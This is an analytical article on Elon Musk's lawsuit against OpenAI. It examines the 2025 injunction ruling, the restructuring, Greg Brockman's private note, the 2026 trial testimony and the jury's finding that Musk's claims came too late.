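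### Why a toss-up was not enough

The judge called Musk's likelihood of success a "toss-up", which might still have been enough on the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale. She set out that scale at the start of her order but didn't return to it when she reached the trust, apparently because she considered the remaining factors "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". Unless Musk's gifts had created a trust, he had nothing to protect and OpenAI had nothing to breach. The other factors couldn't make up for the doubt about the trust, because they were subject to the same doubt.

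Assuming there was a trust, the judge sided with Musk on the remaining questions. Preventing a breach would be in the public interest, given the charitable purposes in OpenAI's founding certificates. The balance of equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", since Altman and Brockman had disavowed any intention of using OpenAI to enrich themselves. She did not think it unfair to freeze OpenAI's corporate form, provided the case moved quickly.

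Musk's lawyers had described the irreparable harm as an unfair advantage that OpenAI gained by raising tax-subsidized money, using it to develop technology, and then moving the technology into for-profit companies. At the hearing, the judge said more simply that people shouldn't get a tax deduction for giving to a nonprofit that can then convert the money to for-profit use. The lawyers agreed, and in her order she accepted that using "the public's money" to fund such a conversion does significant and irreparable harm.

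Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, said in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* that this part didn't really make sense to her. Musk himself had benefited from the deduction, and she thought only the tax authorities could object to it. She also doubted that OpenAI had saved much through its own tax exemption, because it had made little or no profit. The test concerns harm to the plaintiff, but lost tax revenue harms taxpayers, and a later award of money can usually replace it. The difficulty of unwinding a finished conversion, which Chan Loui also mentioned, would have been a better reason.

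Musk had meanwhile weakened his own case on this point. On 10 February, six days after the hearing, his lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers. OpenAI asked the judge to consider the letter, arguing that Musk apparently objected to any transfer of the assets except one to himself. His lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant". She allowed it into the record but said that she didn't need it, "although it does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". (Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) reported that she denied OpenAI's request as moot. In fact she granted it, and called it moot.)

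She didn't explain the remark, but presumably she meant that money could make up for a transfer if Musk would accept one at the right price. But Musk later said he would drop the bid if OpenAI dropped the conversion, so he may have made the bid partly to obstruct the conversion. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid. Meyer pointed out that the offer also gave the attorneys general a figure to hold OpenAI to if it planned to give the nonprofit less than $97.4 billion in cash or shares.

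The judge ended by offering a trial in the autumn of 2025 on the trust claim, possibly together with the related contract claims. The other claims would have to wait, and she didn't expect the full case to be ready until 2027 or 2028. She thought the public interest in preventing an unlawful conversion justified holding this trial sooner.

### How to read the ruling

Both sides treated the ruling as a victory. Toberoff said he was pleased with the offer of an early trial and would accept it, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). He said he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman took Musk's money knowing it had to benefit the public. OpenAI titled its post *The court rejects Elon's latest attempt to slow OpenAI down*.

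OpenAI arguably won that day, since it remained free to restructure, but it now faced a trial over its plan and an approaching deadline to complete it. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that investors in the October 2024 round could ask for their $6.6 billion back if OpenAI didn't convert within two years. Michael Dorff, who runs a business law institute at UCLA, told Lovely that the ruling was "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial would make it hard for OpenAI to move quickly.

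Lovely went further, saying he thought Musk had lost because his standing was uncertain, and that the judge had made a point of signaling that the conversion might be unlawful. Chan Loui similarly told 80,000 Hours that the problem was still whether Musk had standing, and that the judge was otherwise "very sympathetic". A former OpenAI employee told Lovely that if Musk had standing, his chance of winning was "definitely over 75%".

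Footnote 11 of the order is hard to reconcile with this. In it, the judge considered OpenAI's challenge to Musk's standing on the trust claim, found his standing "sufficient as a settlor" (the legal term for someone who creates a trust), and refused to dismiss the claim on this ground. She noted that an older and a newer edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of US trust law, differ on the subject, and she followed the "modern trend" in Musk's favor. Musk lost because she couldn't tell whether there had ever been a trust. The passages that Lovely and Chan Loui found sympathetic all depend on a trust having existed, and she had to discuss the factors they cover anyway because those factors are part of the test for an injunction.

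The questions of standing and whether a trust existed overlap. Musk can be a settlor only if there is a trust, so without one he would lose his standing too. Chan Loui comes close to saying this when she explains that Musk needed something like a contract to sue. The judge also limited her finding on standing to "purposes of this motion". But it still matters which question was the obstacle. If it was only standing, the judge had more or less decided that OpenAI was in the wrong and was waiting for a suitable plaintiff. If it was the existence of the trust, she was still undecided about the core of Musk's case, and the former employee's 75% has little support in the order.

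Lovely also wrote that the judge had repeatedly emphasized the attorneys general's standing to challenge the conversion. But her ruling mentioned the California attorney general's right to sue only in the part on self-dealing, and didn't mention Delaware's attorney general. Chan Loui argued more soundly that the attorneys general could still challenge the conversion if Musk lost, because OpenAI's own commitments to the public make its assets charitable, whatever his emails show.

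Joe Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, also called the ruling a win for Musk, but his reading is closer to the ruling's text. He told Piedmont Exedra that the judge thought there "might well be a charitable trust" and needed more evidence to decide.

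## What sworn testimony and the 2026 trial added

Musk's case went to trial in April 2026, after OpenAI had finished restructuring. In a countersuit on 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) had repeated its account of the events of 2017 and accused Musk and xAI of trying to damage it through press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets that February. It asked the judge to order Musk to stop and to hold him responsible for the harm.

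This account was somewhat fairer to Musk than the December summary. OpenAI now said he had demanded sole control "at least in the short term" and quoted his demand that the others "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". But it attributed that demand to anger at losing control and still left out Altman's enthusiastic reply about the nonprofit. OpenAI also said that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all agreed with Musk that it was time to create a for-profit. That supports the title of the December post, but it also makes the assurances Musk received that September look less firm.

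The countersuit was more useful on Musk's other alleged condition, that OpenAI would share its technology. It quoted a January 2016 exchange in which Sutskever proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, and said it was "totally OK to not share science". OpenAI said Musk agreed. If so, he is very unlikely to have made full openness a condition of his gifts, though the exchange is not evidence about whether he required a nonprofit.

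In its counterclaims, OpenAI again gave no document for its allegation that Musk wanted $80 billion for Mars, but it said Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever. In August 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the counterclaims and permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims, including two for racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

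### The conversion that went ahead

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan that Musk had asked the court to block and said the nonprofit would stay in charge. OpenAI told the court in April 2026 that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the restructuring for over a year. OpenAI negotiated with both, added provisions confirming the nonprofit's control, and closed the deal on 28 October 2025 after they approved it. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit received about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%. At trial, defense lawyers valued the nonprofit's stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

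How much control the nonprofit kept is debatable. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) described it as still in control of the for-profit business. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, who wrote that the nonprofit's board no longer had "sole control". The nonprofit holds about a quarter of the shares, so any control it has must come from special governance rights. Still, the December 2024 plan would have taken that control away, so Musk's side got part of what it wanted without an injunction. The attorneys general probably deserve much of the credit, though the approaching trial may have helped.

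Musk did not try to block the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI pointed out that he learned of the terms in September 2025 and neither sought an injunction nor amended his complaint after the deal closed. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified in a deposition, a sworn interview before trial, that his concern was "earlier" restructurings and not the 2025 transaction. OpenAI chose that extract, but it is awkward for Musk, who had told the court in 2024 that the coming conversion was an emergency. He did not ask the court to undo the deal until 7 April 2026, three weeks before the trial. Schizer's answer also shifted the focus of the case to events several years old, which became very important when the jury considered whether Musk had sued within the time limit.

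### Brockman's private note

OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling that would have decided the case without a trial. At a hearing on 7 January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk at the founding that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). Eight days later, she allowed four claims against OpenAI to go forward: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment, as listed in MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

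The ruling was a limited victory for Musk. To avoid summary judgment, he only had to show that a reasonable jury could find for him, and the judge described the evidence as unclear. But she rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost his standing by giving through intermediaries, because she thought accepting it would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

Bloomberg Government reported that, on fraud, the judge pointed to two documents about Brockman. In a September 2017 email, Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". This is apparently one of the Zilis emails that OpenAI left out of its December post. Two months later, Brockman wrote in a private note: "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He didn't want to say so because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he presumably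 meant a benefit corporation, the kind of company Musk's wealth manager had reportedly registered that September.

This document is the most damaging to OpenAI on whether there was a promise. Brockman wrote it for himself, so it is better evidence of what he thought than anything he sent to Musk, and it shows that he considered a for-profit possible within months. Musk was still supporting OpenAI at the time, he says because of a commitment to the nonprofit. Toberoff said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances" by OpenAI's leaders.

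The note alone doesn't prove that anyone lied. Brockman may have changed his mind between September and November, and he may have written that he couldn't claim to be committed because he was trying to avoid a lie. The note also doesn't show what Altman was thinking, although Altman gave Musk the best-known assurance. The surrounding entries might answer some of these questions, but OpenAI has resisted releasing more of the journal. In February 2026 it told a judge in a separate copyright case that a demand for the journal was a "severe invasion of privacy", Law360 reported.

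The note fits poorly with both sides' simpler accounts. Musk's lawyers had accused Altman and Brockman of pressing him towards a for-profit, but Brockman seems to have been undecided in November 2017. OpenAI's December post was about Musk's wishes and did not mention that Brockman privately doubted the commitment Musk had been asking for.

### What the witnesses said

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The judge had split it into a liability phase followed by a remedies phase, and had limited the jury to advising her, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. She told the court that the case depended on whom the jurors would believe. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) judged that there was still no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks of testimony.

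Musk testified first. His side's most useful new evidence was a 2015 text exchange in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". According to Law360, Altman wrote weeks later that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. This is better evidence that Musk attached a condition to his money than most of the emails the judge had listed in 2025, because he raised governance before he gave any. But he didn't say which direction would be wrong, and Altman described a plan without promising to keep to it forever. Musk himself had suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

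Musk told the jurors that the case was very simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." He said OpenAI did this by creating a for-profit that became "the main thing", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He seems to object to how large the for-profit grew as much as to its existence. That position fits the 2017 messages better than opposition to any for-profit would, but it is also a vaguer condition to attach to a gift.

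Altman testified that Musk's attempts to gain more control had worried him. He said OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) added that the two men had competed to be chief executive in the early years. Sutskever and Brockman had raised both points in their September 2017 letter. Altman's side told the jury that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. Altman had a great deal to lose, but this denial is consistent with the emails, since his 2017 reply expressed enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure without saying how long it would last.

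Brockman and Zilis, who had exchanged the text about Musk wanting 50 to 60% of the shares, also testified. In their accounts of the verdict, AP, Law360 and Michigan Public did not report what either said about that figure. AP and Law360 reported that Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion, or roughly 3.5% of a company valued at $852 billion. In 2017, Zilis had thought Brockman might accept about 6% under Musk's terms, though founders' shares usually shrink as a company issues more stock. Musk's lawyers used the $30 billion to argue that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves. The stake's current value is poor evidence of what Brockman intended in 2017, when he and Sutskever had offered to give up equity.

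Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. His testimony helps Microsoft more than OpenAI, because Musk had evidently complained to Altman in 2022.

In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. She was right that no document set out binding terms, but Zilis's emails and Altman's reply do corroborate Musk's claim that he demanded a commitment to the nonprofit and received some reassurance. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also overstated his case when he said of Altman, "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win." OpenAI's best evidence on control was Musk's own email about board seats, and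 OpenAI won on a point that hardly depended on Altman's credibility.

### Too late to sue

On the morning of 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. They did not decide the two fraud claims, for which Brockman's note mattered most. The judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and accepted it as her own. She dismissed the trust and enrichment claims from the bench, along with the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

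The time limit, or statute of limitations, runs roughly from when a plaintiff knew or should have known of the wrong. Law360 and Goldman put it at three years, which reaches back to August 2021 when counted from Musk's federal lawsuit. The Ringer (2026) reported two years for the trust claim and three for unjust enrichment. Musk said he realized that Altman and Brockman had broken the trust only in late 2022, when Microsoft's $10 billion deal became known. The jury evidently thought he knew enough much earlier.

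The clearer it was that Musk had given money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, the harder it was to explain why he didn't object in March 2019, when Altman sent him the announcement of a for-profit arm. He could answer that a company with capped profits under a nonprofit's control seemed tolerable, and that the later Microsoft deal was different in kind. But that would make his condition more complicated than "stay a nonprofit", and his lawyers would have had to show that OpenAI's leaders had understood and accepted the more complicated version.

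The jury found that Musk had sued too late, but AP, Law360 and Michigan Public did not connect that finding to any particular message among the emails OpenAI published in December 2024. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), which cited the New York Times, the jury found that Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. None of the messages published in December dates from that year. OpenAI did use some of these emails in its counterclaims to show what Musk knew. It argued that the for-profit arm "was no secret", since Musk had advance notice of it and turned down equity. OpenAI's co-founders also said that Musk had known of the plans all along, PBS reported. The defense separately argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the deadline.

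The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, The Decoder (2026) reported. A late claim fails regardless of its merits, so they did not have to decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, what he had been promised, or whether anyone had broken the promise. They also did not reach OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands", which argued that Musk's misconduct in trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should bar his claims.

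Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Musk complained, correctly, that the court had not ruled on the merits, but added that "the only question is WHEN they did it". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had not been asked about Musk's motives.

### The appeal

Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that advisory jury verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so Musk would have to challenge the judge's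 own decision.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claims from the bench and promised a brief written ruling. Even a successful appeal might not settle the trust question. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicted that the appeals court would consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have realized that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, he would probably still need another trial to establish what he had been promised. The verdict also left OpenAI's counterclaims undecided, because the jury answered questions only about Musk's claims.
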